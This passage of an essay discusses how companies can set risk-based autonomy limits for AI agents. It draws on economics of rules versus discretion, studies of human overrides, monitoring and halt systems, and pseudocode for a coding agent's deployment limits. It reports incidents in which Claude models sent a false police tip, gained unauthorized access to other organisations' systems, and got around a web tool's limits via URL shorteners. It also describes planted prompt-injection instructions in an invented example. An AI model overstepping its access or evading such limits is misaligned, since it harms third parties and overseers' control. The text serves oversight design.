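RiskGate combines the three margins into an index, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. An index of 1 would mean that all three measured quantities are at zero, far from their limits. RiskGate then fits a straight line through the last 50 values of the index and calculates when the line will reach zero.

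The second example shows that this method can warn too late, because the index is an average and healthy margins can hide one that is shrinking. An agent handles loan applications, and the gap between how often the system blocks one group and how often it blocks everyone else grows steadily. After 300 applications the gap is 0.156, and at that rate it will pass its limit of 0.25 after about 180 more. But the other two margins are healthy, so the index is still 0.76 and falling slowly, and its trend line reaches zero only after another 1,219 applications.

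Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the problem and rely on separate checks of each limit for an earlier warning. The index's estimate, which they call conservative, errs on the unsafe side because it leads the company to think it has more time than it does. A company would do better to act on whichever margin will run out first.

RiskGate can tighten limits automatically but never loosen them, because an attacker could otherwise keep the agent's behavior looking normal until RiskGate loosened the limits. If its settings have become too strict, it flags them for a person to change. The equivalent at a dam would be lowering the lake when a storm is forecast but never keeping extra water when the forecast is dry. RiskGate's approach is safer, but it can't provide the main benefit of a forecast-informed rule, which is more autonomy when the risk is low.

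Nobody has yet published a trial of RiskGate on working agents. Marín and Chaudhary checked the design on paper, with the two calculated examples and a comparison with 11 failures that other researchers had documented. They rate its coverage as high for two of the failures, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating is for agents working together, because RiskGate monitors each agent separately, so it would probably have been little help in July. The comparison shows which failures the design might detect, but not how many it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. A company needs both numbers to decide whether the warnings are worth acting on.

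A forecast must also give enough warning to act. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' performance typically began to decline after 73 interactions. If an interaction is roughly one action, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would reach that point in under an hour. That could be enough time to restore an approval step, but not to find reviewers in the middle of the night.

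### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress describe what models in general will be able to do a year or more from now. A company can use them to estimate how long a limit is likely to remain suitable, but not to determine whether its agent can safely deploy code this afternoon.

Forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

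Such errors matter most for limits that depend on what an agent is unable to do. A company might let its agent use the internet because the current model is poor at hacking, and plan to reconsider in a year, when forecasters expect models to be better at it. Given how forecasters did on Cybench, the company should probably reconsider after a few months, and in any case whenever it changes the model.

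## How much room should the person in charge have?

A company can't foresee every danger from its agent, so it has to decide how far the person in charge may depart from the rule or formula it adopts. That person needs some room to respond to dangers nobody anticipated, but with unlimited room they may waive the rule whenever it gets in the way. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, and researchers later measured how well managers and judges do when they overrule a formula.

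### Why people abandon good policies

A well-informed official with good intentions can do worse with discretion than with a binding rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. It could announce that it won't pay for flood protection there, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers puts up dams and levees. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

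The government in this example has a problem even though it is neither ignorant nor shortsighted, because people act on what they expect it to do later, and the houses are already built by the time it decides. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that complaints about a greedy despot are easy to explain, but that it was surprising to find a problem even in a society of identical households. The argument matters a lot when other people can plan around the decision. It has little bearing on how to handle a flood once it starts, because the storm doesn't depend on what dam operators are expected to do.

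A product team can do that. Suppose an engineer must review all of the coding agent's changes before a product launch. The team can get ready by finishing early, which costs 2 units. If it isn't ready, postponing the launch costs 10, while launching without review leads to expected losses of 4, mostly for customers and other departments. (The figures are invented.)

1. On launch day the team isn't ready. The head of engineering compares 10 with 4 and waives the review.
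2. The team saw this coming, so it never spent the 2 units on getting ready.
3. The company loses 4. If the head had been unable to waive the review, the team would have finished early and the company would have lost only 2.

Waiving the review was the best choice on launch day. The company lost the extra 2 units because the team could count on the waiver.

Waivers may not even speed up launches in the long run. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

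u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* its normal rate, x inflation, xᵉ expected inflation, and λ a positive constant. A government that chooses afresh each year is tempted to raise inflation to reduce unemployment. People come to expect this, so xᵉ rises to match x and unemployment returns to u*, but inflation stays higher. Similarly, if the head of engineering regularly waives reviews to meet deadlines, the sales staff may start promising dates that assume a waiver. The company would then launch unreviewed code without getting ahead of schedule.

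AI developers' promises are open to the same doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. The company may have learned that the promise was a bad one, though outsiders can't easily tell. Either way, staff have less reason to get safeguards ready on time if they expect the company to rewrite the requirement.

This argument allows the limit to move. Kydland and Prescott consider rules that respond to the state of the economy, and a company could similarly bind itself to a formula that reduces review when the measured risk is low. The product team would still have to prepare, as long as an approaching launch date isn't a reason to loosen the limit. So the argument favors forecast-informed rules over discretion about as much as it favors fixed rules over discretion.

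### When a detailed rule is worth writing

A rule can cover only the situations its writers anticipated, so OpenAI had to rely on judgment when it halted its training runs in September 2026.

Even for situations that people can foresee, a detailed rule may not be worth the effort. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes legal rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content courts set afterward. "No unreviewed changes of more than ten lines" is a rule, while "Deploy only what is reasonably safe" is a standard whose meaning the company would work out after something broke. People are more likely to know and follow a rule because they can easily find out what it requires. The engineers at Wivenhoe Dam had to wait years for courts to decide how they should have predicted the lake's level, and then two courts disagreed.

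Rules normally take more work to write, and standards take more work each time someone applies them. The choice therefore depends on how often the situation comes up. Let W be the hours needed to write the rule, r the hours needed to apply it to one case, and s the hours needed to judge one case without it. The rule saves time after n cases if

n × (s − r) > W.

Suppose that writing a good rule for small code changes takes 40 hours, checking a change against it takes three minutes, and judging a change from scratch takes half an hour. After 89 changes, the rule has saved more time than it took to write. If the agent submits 50 changes a day, that happens on the second day. A request to connect the agent to the payroll system might come once a year, and the head of engineering should probably think about it when it does. Emergencies are also rare, but people may not have half an hour to think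 during one, so it's worth deciding some things beforehand.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats detail as a separate question from timing. If a company's ten-line rule lets through a three-line change to the login page, the rule is too crude. The company could fix this either by giving someone discretion or by adding an exception for the login page to the rule.

### Discretion under a ceiling

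The company can also let an official decide within limits. Bengt Holmström analyzed this option in 1977, in what became the standard model of delegation. Economists call the two parties the principal and the agent, but this section uses "company" and "official" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

Let x be the right level of autonomy today, on a scale from 0 (a person approves everything) to 1 (a person approves nothing). All values of x are equally likely. The company delegates the choice to the official because only the official can see x. But the official always wants x + b, where b is a bias toward more autonomy, perhaps because the official's bonus depends on shipping products. The company's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and x.

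If the company fixes the level in advance, its best choice is one half, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If it gives the official a free hand, the level is always too high by b, so the loss is b². The third option is discretion up to a ceiling c, and the best ceiling takes a few steps to find:

1. The official picks x + b whenever that is no higher than c, which means whenever x is at most c − b. These cases are a share c − b of the total, and each has a loss of b².
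2. In all other cases the official picks c, with a loss of (c − x)². Adding this up for every x from c − b to 1 gives [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.
3. The average loss is therefore L = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.
4. As c rises, L changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The loss is lowest where this rate is zero, so the best ceiling is c = 1 − b.
5. Putting that back into L gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

The table compares the average losses:

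| Official's bias (b) | Fixed level of one half | Free discretion | Best ceiling | Discretion under that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |

Free discretion is better than a fixed level only when the bias is below about 0.29. Discretion under the best ceiling is better than both for any bias between 0 and one half, but it improves little on free discretion when the bias is small and little on a fixed level when the bias is large. At a bias of one half, the best ceiling is also one half and the official would always choose it, so the company might as well fix the level itself.

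The ceiling works because it is right on average in the cases where the official reaches it. With a bias of 0.2, the official reaches the ceiling of 0.8 whenever x is above 0.6, and in those cases x averages 0.8. In general, the best ceiling is the level the company would choose if it knew only that the official had reached the ceiling (Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*).

Holmström proved that in this setting no more complicated restriction, such as a menu of three permitted levels, would do better. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek extend the analysis to more general cases and find that letting the official choose anything within a range is best if the two sides' preferences are close enough. Their earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (2004), covers a company that can't bind itself to accept an official's decisions but deals with a series of officials over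 time. They again find a threshold best for small biases. Lake Mendocino's manual sets a similar limit, leaving the water manager free to decide within the extra 11,650 acre-feet but not beyond it.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the company knows the official's bias. If the company sets the ceiling at 0.8, expecting a bias of 0.2, but the bias is really 0.4, its average loss is 0.088, slightly worse than with a fixed level. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets a ceiling of 0.6 for an official with a bias of 0.2, its average loss is 0.040, the same as with no ceiling. Neither mistake is disastrous, but either one removes the benefit of setting the right ceiling.

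Squaring the gap also treats too much autonomy as no worse than too little, which seems wrong for an agent that could leak customers' data. If an excess is k times as bad as an equal shortfall, the same steps give a ceiling of 1 − b√k, as long as this is no lower than b. For a bias of 0.2, the ceiling falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when an excess is four times as bad, and to 0.4 when it is nine times as bad. A fairly strict ceiling can therefore make sense even for an official the company mostly trusts.

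Real officials also have to work to find the right level. Ball and Gao point out that someone with little control over a decision gains little from learning more about it. A head of engineering who can never change the agent's limits has no reason to read its logs, which is an argument for allowing some room. They also find that if the bias is small enough, the best policy forbids the choice an official would make without research. With a bias of 0.2, an official who knows nothing about today's risk would choose 0.7. The company would rule out levels close to 0.7 and permit lower and somewhat higher ones, so the official would have to learn today's risk to choose well. I doubt many companies would write such a gap into a policy, but they could get a similar effect by refusing any change proposed without evidence.

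The most important omission is probably that officials misjudge x. Suppose the official's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the true value, and the official still adds a bias of 0.2. The average loss under free discretion is then 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, almost as high as with a fixed level. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the loss is about 0.10 and the fixed level is better. The case for discretion therefore depends on how good people's judgment is, which researchers have measured in other fields.

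### The broken leg

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies in which experts and formulas both made predictions about human health and behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of the studies, the difference was small or favored the experts.

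The psychologist Paul Meehl raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas alone. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, because he usually does. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include. Similarly, a head of engineering might know that the only person who understands the payment system is in the hospital this week, which the company's risk formula doesn't take into account.

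The reply is that people see too many broken legs, or exceptions to the formula. Robyn Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", as quoted by CogSci Summaries, a site with notes on research papers. False exceptions can cancel out the gain from real ones. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right, and an expert spots 20 real broken legs among its errors. Correcting only those raises the score to 920. But if the expert also overrules the formula in 100 ordinary cases, where it is right about 92% of the time, the expert fixes about eight errors and creates 92 new ones, and the score falls to 836. Two dozen false exceptions would be enough to erase the gain.

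Dawes and colleagues still see a role for people. The same notes describe variables based on human observation as irreplaceable, and someone has to notice the broken leg before a formula can use it. People seem to do badly at deciding how much weight to give it.

### Managers and judges who overrule the formula

Newer studies test this directly by following people who could see a formula's recommendation and were free to ignore it. If these people mainly ignored it when they knew something important, their exceptions should have turned out well.

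In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The companies wanted workers to stay longer because the median worker left after 99 days and training took weeks. Workers hired after the companies introduced the test stayed about 25% longer. The researchers counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location.

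The researchers also checked whether those managers had unusually weak green applicants to choose from. They looked at people whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Where the manager had first hired a red applicant, the yellows and greens hired later stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red hire. Where the manager had first hired a yellow, the greens hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellow hire, but that estimate is imprecise. The exceptions don't seem to have brought in more productive workers either, at least at the six companies with data on output per hour.

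The researchers couldn't see job offers, which weakens the study. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, they counted it as an exception. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. A head of engineering's work sounds closer to that than to hiring for a call center.

Bail judges make higher-stakes decisions and can see a lot that their formula leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges had to release most defendants while limiting how many missed court or were arrested again. A formula recommended release or detention, and the judges overruled it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those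 it recommended detaining.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the formula had chosen which 80% to release. They could make these estimates because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

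Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to overrule it. The other 10% beat the formula. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on things like mental health, substance abuse and money problems, which the formula ignored, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. So Meehl was right that some people know important facts that a formula leaves out and use them well.

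Ideally, only those people would get discretion, but even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. Their résumés didn't help much either. The good judges had about as many years of experience as the others, and the one notable difference was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. A typical judge overruled the formula about 110 times. A head of engineering who overrules the risk formula twice a month would take about four and a half years to reach that number, and even then the company might not know whether the overrides were any good.

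Recommendations can also change what people do without giving them new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) stresses in *Who decides?* that the predictions of risk hadn't changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a release is easier to defend when the formula supported it. A head of engineering may likewise find it easier to grant autonomy when the screen shows "grant" than when it shows a 1% risk, so the company should be careful about which decisions its formula makes easier.

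### Overriding toward caution

An official can override a formula to withdraw autonomy or to grant more of it. In principle, both kinds of override deserve the same treatment, because the risk tolerance already reflects the harm from needless restrictions and from incidents. An official who judged the risk perfectly could therefore safely override in either direction.

The case for treating overrides that grant autonomy differently from those that withdraw it is that officials make mistakes, and wrongly granting autonomy can cost much more. In the earlier example, a day without autonomy costs 1 unit, an incident costs 50, and the risk tolerance is 2%. If the official wrongly withdraws autonomy on a day with a 1% risk, the company pays 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, so the mistake costs 0.5. If the official wrongly grants autonomy on a day with a 10% risk, the company saves 1 unit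 but takes on an expected loss of 5, so the mistake costs 4. Needless caution can never cost more than 1 unit a day. If most people's overrides are about as good as a coin flip, the company should make it harder to grant autonomy than to withdraw it. Experienced users of Claude Code already rely on being able to interrupt the agent at once.

Caution can have drawbacks, however. Requiring approval again for hundreds of harmless changes uses up the attention that engineers need for the dangerous one. It also isn't always clear which choice is cautious. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish, and the managers at Oroville held back water out of caution, to protect the power plant.

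People in charge may also be too cautious for the wrong reasons. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), they found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. This changed misconduct very little, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward. A head of engineering could easily want too much autonomy for the agent before a launch and too little after another company's outage makes the news. In the delegation model, b would change sign, and the company would need to set a minimum level of autonomy as well as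 a maximum.

Excessive caution is also harder to detect. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out directly whether the judge was wrong to detain them. A company that requires approval for an agent's changes can more easily check whether it is being too cautious, because the agent still proposes changes and reviewers can record how many would have done harm. If the company cuts off the agent's internet access altogether, it can't find out directly whether the agent would have done harm with it.

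On balance, overriding the formula should be easier when withdrawing autonomy than when granting it, but a withdrawal should lapse after a set time unless someone can show why it is still needed. An official who wants to grant more autonomy than the formula allows should have to name a specific fact that the formula lacks, and should still stay under the ceiling. A launch date doesn't qualify, because the product team knew about it all along.

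## What would a policy that adapts to risk look like?

The head of engineering can override a rule only if the company has written one. The rule could limit how many small changes the coding agent may deploy each day without an engineer's review, and the limit could change with the estimated risk. In an invented example, the agent submits 50 small changes a day and two engineers can properly review 60, so they could check every change if they had to.

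### The parts and the reasons for them

| Part of the policy | Reason |
|---|---|
| Actions that nobody can undo always need approval, and so does any change to code that handles logins or customers' data. | When an incident is costly enough, a permanent limit beats even a fairly good forecast. |
| For other changes, the limit moves between 0 and a ceiling of 30 unreviewed deployments a day. | At Lake Mendocino, a ceiling improved protection in the worst simulated floods. |
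| The company accepts at most a 2% risk of a serious incident per day. | An incident costs this company as much as 50 days without autonomy. |
| The company withdraws autonomy at once and grants it slowly. | At Oroville, each postponement left operators needing a larger flow later. |
| The limit returns to zero when the monitoring fails or the model changes. | On Gray Swan's test, one Claude model's record was a poor guide to the next. |
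| One person can override toward caution. Overriding toward autonomy takes two. | Most bail judges did worse than the formula they overruled, and needless caution usually costs less than an incident. |
| Whoever makes a decision writes down the reasons at the time. | The engineers at Wivenhoe later gave conflicting accounts of their own decisions. |
| The company holds a drill every month and reviews the policy every six months. | Wivenhoe's manual contradicted itself, and Lake Mendocino's flood schedule went unchanged for 66 years. |

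The company also needs a risk estimate that it can update every morning, and serious incidents are too rare to base one on. With 30 unreviewed deployments a day, each can carry a risk of at most 0.067%. By the 3/n bound, the company would need 4,500 deployments without an incident to show that the risk is that low, which would take 90 working days at 50 deployments a day.

So the company counts something more common. A monitoring program checks every change and flags those in which the agent broke a rule, for example by editing a file outside its task. From tests with planted dangers, the company estimates that 2% of flagged changes would cause a serious incident if nobody reviewed them. This gives

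risk per unreviewed change = 0.02 × (flags in the last 200 changes / 200).

With two flags, each change carries a 0.02% risk, so 30 unreviewed changes carry a total risk of about 0.6%. With 40 flags, each change carries a 0.4% risk, so the company can allow only five unreviewed changes before reaching the 2% total risk it accepts.

### The policy as pseudocode

```
every morning:
    if the monitor is down,
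       or the current model hasn't passed its tests,
       or the monitor has checked fewer than 200 of that model's changes:
        limit = 0
    else:
        flags   = max(1, flagged changes among the last 200)
        risk    = 0.02 * flags / 200         # per unreviewed change
        allowed = min(30, 0.02 / risk)       # 2% a day; round down
        if allowed < limit:
            limit = allowed                  # withdraw at once
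        else:
            limit = min(limit + 2, allowed)  # grant slowly
    write down the limit, the flags and the reason

when an action is about to run:
    if nobody could undo it, or it touches logins or customers' data:
        ask a person
    if it is a deployment and today's unreviewed ones have reached the limit:
        ask a person

when the monitor raises a serious alarm:
    stop the agent unless someone shows within 30 minutes that it is false

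when someone wants to override the limit:
    to lower it: one person, at once; lapses after 7 days unless renewed
    to raise it: two people and a fact the estimate lacks; never above 30
    write down who, why, and how likely they think an incident is
```

The limit can fall from 30 to 5 in one morning but takes almost three weeks to return to 30. OpenAI was similarly slow to resume work after its August pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company ran smaller training jobs to test its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold.

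The sliding scale is more lenient than a pure cost comparison. If every review cost the same, the company should stop skipping reviews entirely at seven flags, when the expected loss from skipping one first exceeds the cost of doing it. Reducing skipped reviews gradually makes sense if reviewers tire, because the fiftieth review of the day then costs more than the twentieth and catches less.

This short policy doesn't specify whether rewriting the agent's instructions counts as changing the model, or whether four ten-line changes submitted together count as one. An engineer on call at night would have to guess. More rules would settle these questions but raise others, and people are less likely to remember a long policy correctly in an emergency. The monthly drill can reveal such gaps, and the company should fix the ones that matter and leave the rest to the judgment of whoever is on call.

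### Four invented weeks

Suppose the limit stands at 20 on a Friday. The next four weeks go like this:

- Week 1 is clean. Every morning there are two flags among the last 200 changes, and the limit rises by two a day.
- In week 2, the agent starts reading a document in which attackers have planted instructions. The monitor flags 8 changes on Monday, 16 on Tuesday and 15 on Wednesday. That evening the engineers find the document and remove it. There is one more flag on Thursday and none on Friday.
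- In week 3, the monitor is down from Tuesday to Thursday. By Friday morning it is working again and has checked the changes it missed, finding nothing unusual.
- In week 4, the company switches to a new model that has passed its tests. The monitor needs four days to check 200 of the new model's changes.

For comparison, a fixed schedule raises the limit by five each week, from 15 to 30. A free decision-maker, the head of engineering without any formula or ceiling, responds to whatever seems most pressing. Each entry below is the number of unreviewed deployments allowed per day, from Monday to Friday where it varies:

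| Week | Adaptive policy | Fixed schedule | Free decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 | 15 | 30 |
| 2. More flags | 30, 20, 8, 5, 5 | 20 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 0 |
| 3. Monitoring outage | 6, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 25 | 0, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 4. New model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Total over four weeks | 208 | 450 | 590 |

The adaptive policy is clearly safer than the schedule or the head's judgment in weeks 3 and 4. The schedule reaches its highest level of autonomy in the week when the company knows least about its agent. The monitor is down on Tuesday of week 3, so the head sees no flags and takes their absence as good news. In week 4, the head is impressed by the new model's benchmark scores.

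In week 2, the adaptive policy barely beats the schedule. Adding up the risk of each unreviewed deployment from Monday to Wednesday gives 0.27 expected incidents under the adaptive policy, 0.31 under the schedule and 0.47 under the head, who doesn't want to delay a launch on Thursday. The adaptive policy's advantage is small because the clean week has just raised its limit to the maximum. It also exceeds its risk tolerance on all three days. On Monday the real risk is almost 10%, but the estimate comes from the four days before the attack. Counting flags over the last 50 changes would make the estimate react faster, but then one or two chance flags could lower the limit.

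A head of engineering who noticed on Tuesday that all the flags involved the same document could have done better than the policy by removing the document and restoring the limit the next day. The formula still had the limit at 6 the following Monday. The override would have allowed the head and one other person to raise the limit early, because the estimate didn't account for the document's removal.

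After a long run of clean weeks, somebody will propose a ceiling of 50. Quiet weeks are weak evidence for that, since they show little about attacks that haven't happened. The company may also lower the 2% figure for flagged changes just because its reviewers did their job. Engineers stop many flagged changes before they do any damage, so after a year the records may show that flagged changes hardly ever cause incidents. It would be safer to change both numbers only at the six-monthly review, and to require new tests as well as a good record.

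People could also game the estimate. A product team in a hurry might persuade engineers to reclassify flags as false alarms, and an attacker could wait until the limit reached 30. Unlike Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate, this policy loosens limits automatically, but its ceiling means an attacker who waits gets at most 30 deployments a day, none of which may touch logins or customers' data. Engineers who don't report to the product team should also check a random sample of unflagged changes, to see whether the flags still mean what they did when the company set the policy.

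### Stopping an agent is faster than noticing it

The four-week example assumes that the monitor flags every bad change on the same day. If it doesn't, the company can't withdraw autonomy in time, no matter how quickly it can stop the agent.

OpenAI can now stop one very quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

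1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model it watches. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

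The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store used when checking permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. Likewise, the coding agent's limit falls to zero during a monitoring outage.

OpenAI can now stop a job far faster than it could in September, and it has also shortened the time people spend deciding. According to 日本時事新聞, training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other alerts, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm before the process is halted. The coding agent's policy uses the same 30-minute limit. At 2,000 actions a day, the agent would take about 40 more actions while people checked.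 If an agent can do serious harm in that many actions, the company should stop it before checking the alert.

But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a program decides to stop the job. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders, and the model filled out a form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

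The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic seems to have been unaware of the tip for most of that time. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, less than three weeks passed between the discovery and the call to the police.

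Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents in July but missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

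The table compares these delays with the time needed to stop a job. The last column uses the coding agent's rate of 2,000 actions a day:

| Delay | Length | Actions the coding agent would take |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a job with Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | About 1 |
| Detecting OpenAI's September incident | 15 minutes | About 20 |
| Discovering the false police tip | More than two months | More than 120,000 |
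| Discovering the January break-in | At least six months | More than 360,000 |

Making the halt ten times faster would save less than one action, while discovering the false tip within a day would have saved more than 120,000. Slow detection also makes the risk estimate less useful, because it can use up all of a forecast's lead time before anyone sees a warning. If the flags in week 2 had arrived two months late, the limit would have stayed at 30 throughout the attack and fallen two months after the engineers dealt with it.

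### Why Anthropic went back to a fixed rule

The false tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of its own web tool. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

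The suspension is a fixed rule that applies to every model in every internal evaluation, whatever the estimated risk, and it works even if nobody is watching. It seems like the right choice for a company that has just learned it may not notice a problem for months, because any estimate of the current risk would leave out the incidents it hadn't found yet. However, the suspension also means that evaluators can no longer see how a model behaves on the live web, where many customers will use it.

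Anthropic is also working on faster detection. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, because that test deliberately involved real websites and filling out a public form isn't an escape.

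Continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the jobs it covers, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by eWeek. A company can be more selective when it checks records afterward. When Anthropic widened its search after the January incident, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. A company could run a search like this every night, but a first stage that looks only for web addresses would miss an agent that deletes the wrong database.

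### Limits that depend on current evidence

The coding agent's policy reacts crudely to change. A new model costs the agent all of its autonomy, even for tasks that the change doesn't affect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a more selective system, which keeps track of the evidence behind each permission:

1. For each piece of evidence, such as a test result, the system checks whether it is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. It counts only evidence that meets both requirements.
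2. This evidence supports claims, such as "the agent can trade safely on its own."
3. A policy converts the supported claims into limits, which can never exceed a ceiling set by the agent's owner.
4. Whenever the limits change, a version number goes up by one. Every approval carries the number that was current when the agent received it, and the system rejects approvals with an old number.

A policy can usefully distinguish whether a test result is valid from whether it still applies. Suppose the coding agent passed its tests on the payment system in May and engineers rebuilt the system in June. The May results are still valid, but they don't apply to the new system. The agent would lose its permission to change payment code until someone repeated the tests, but it could keep its other permissions.

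The version number prevents an agent from using an approval after the limit has changed. If the agent gets permission to deploy at nine, the limit tightens at ten, and the deployment reaches the front of the queue at eleven, the approval no longer works. The pseudocode above has much the same effect because it checks the limit just before an action runs.

Shajari tested the system on a simulated trading agent. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place real orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's evaluation, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose practice trades. The system restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's color theme did not change the permissions, as intended. An order approved before the limits tightened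 never reached the simulated broker.

In another test, two policies received the same evidence about a change in the market. The cautious one cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped real trading, while the tolerant one allowed real orders of up to $5,000. So better record-keeping doesn't remove the need to choose a risk tolerance.

These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that it would prevent losses. The simulation supplied the change in market conditions, so the system didn't have to detect it, and Shajari leaves detecting abnormal behavior to other tools. The tests also didn't cover granting autonomy gradually to an agent that starts with little. The system relies on people to record what each permission depends on. If nobody recorded that the internal reporting tool now connects to customers' data, the agent would keep its permission to change the tool.

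In the trading test, permissions came back in full as soon as conditions were normal. The coding agent's policy could do the same after a monitoring outage, because an outage isn't evidence that the agent has become more dangerous. If the monitor had failed for a day at the end of week 1, the limit would have dropped from 30 to zero and taken 15 working days to recover. Restoring the old limit once the monitor has checked the backlog would avoid most of that loss. A new model is different, because the company has less evidence about it than about the old one.

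### When a plain fixed rule is better

A constant limit of 10 unreviewed deployments a day would have done surprisingly well in the four invented weeks. It would have allowed 200 deployments in total, almost as many as the adaptive policy's 208, and led to fewer expected incidents during the attack in week 2 (0.16 instead of 0.27). It also wouldn't have needed a risk estimate.

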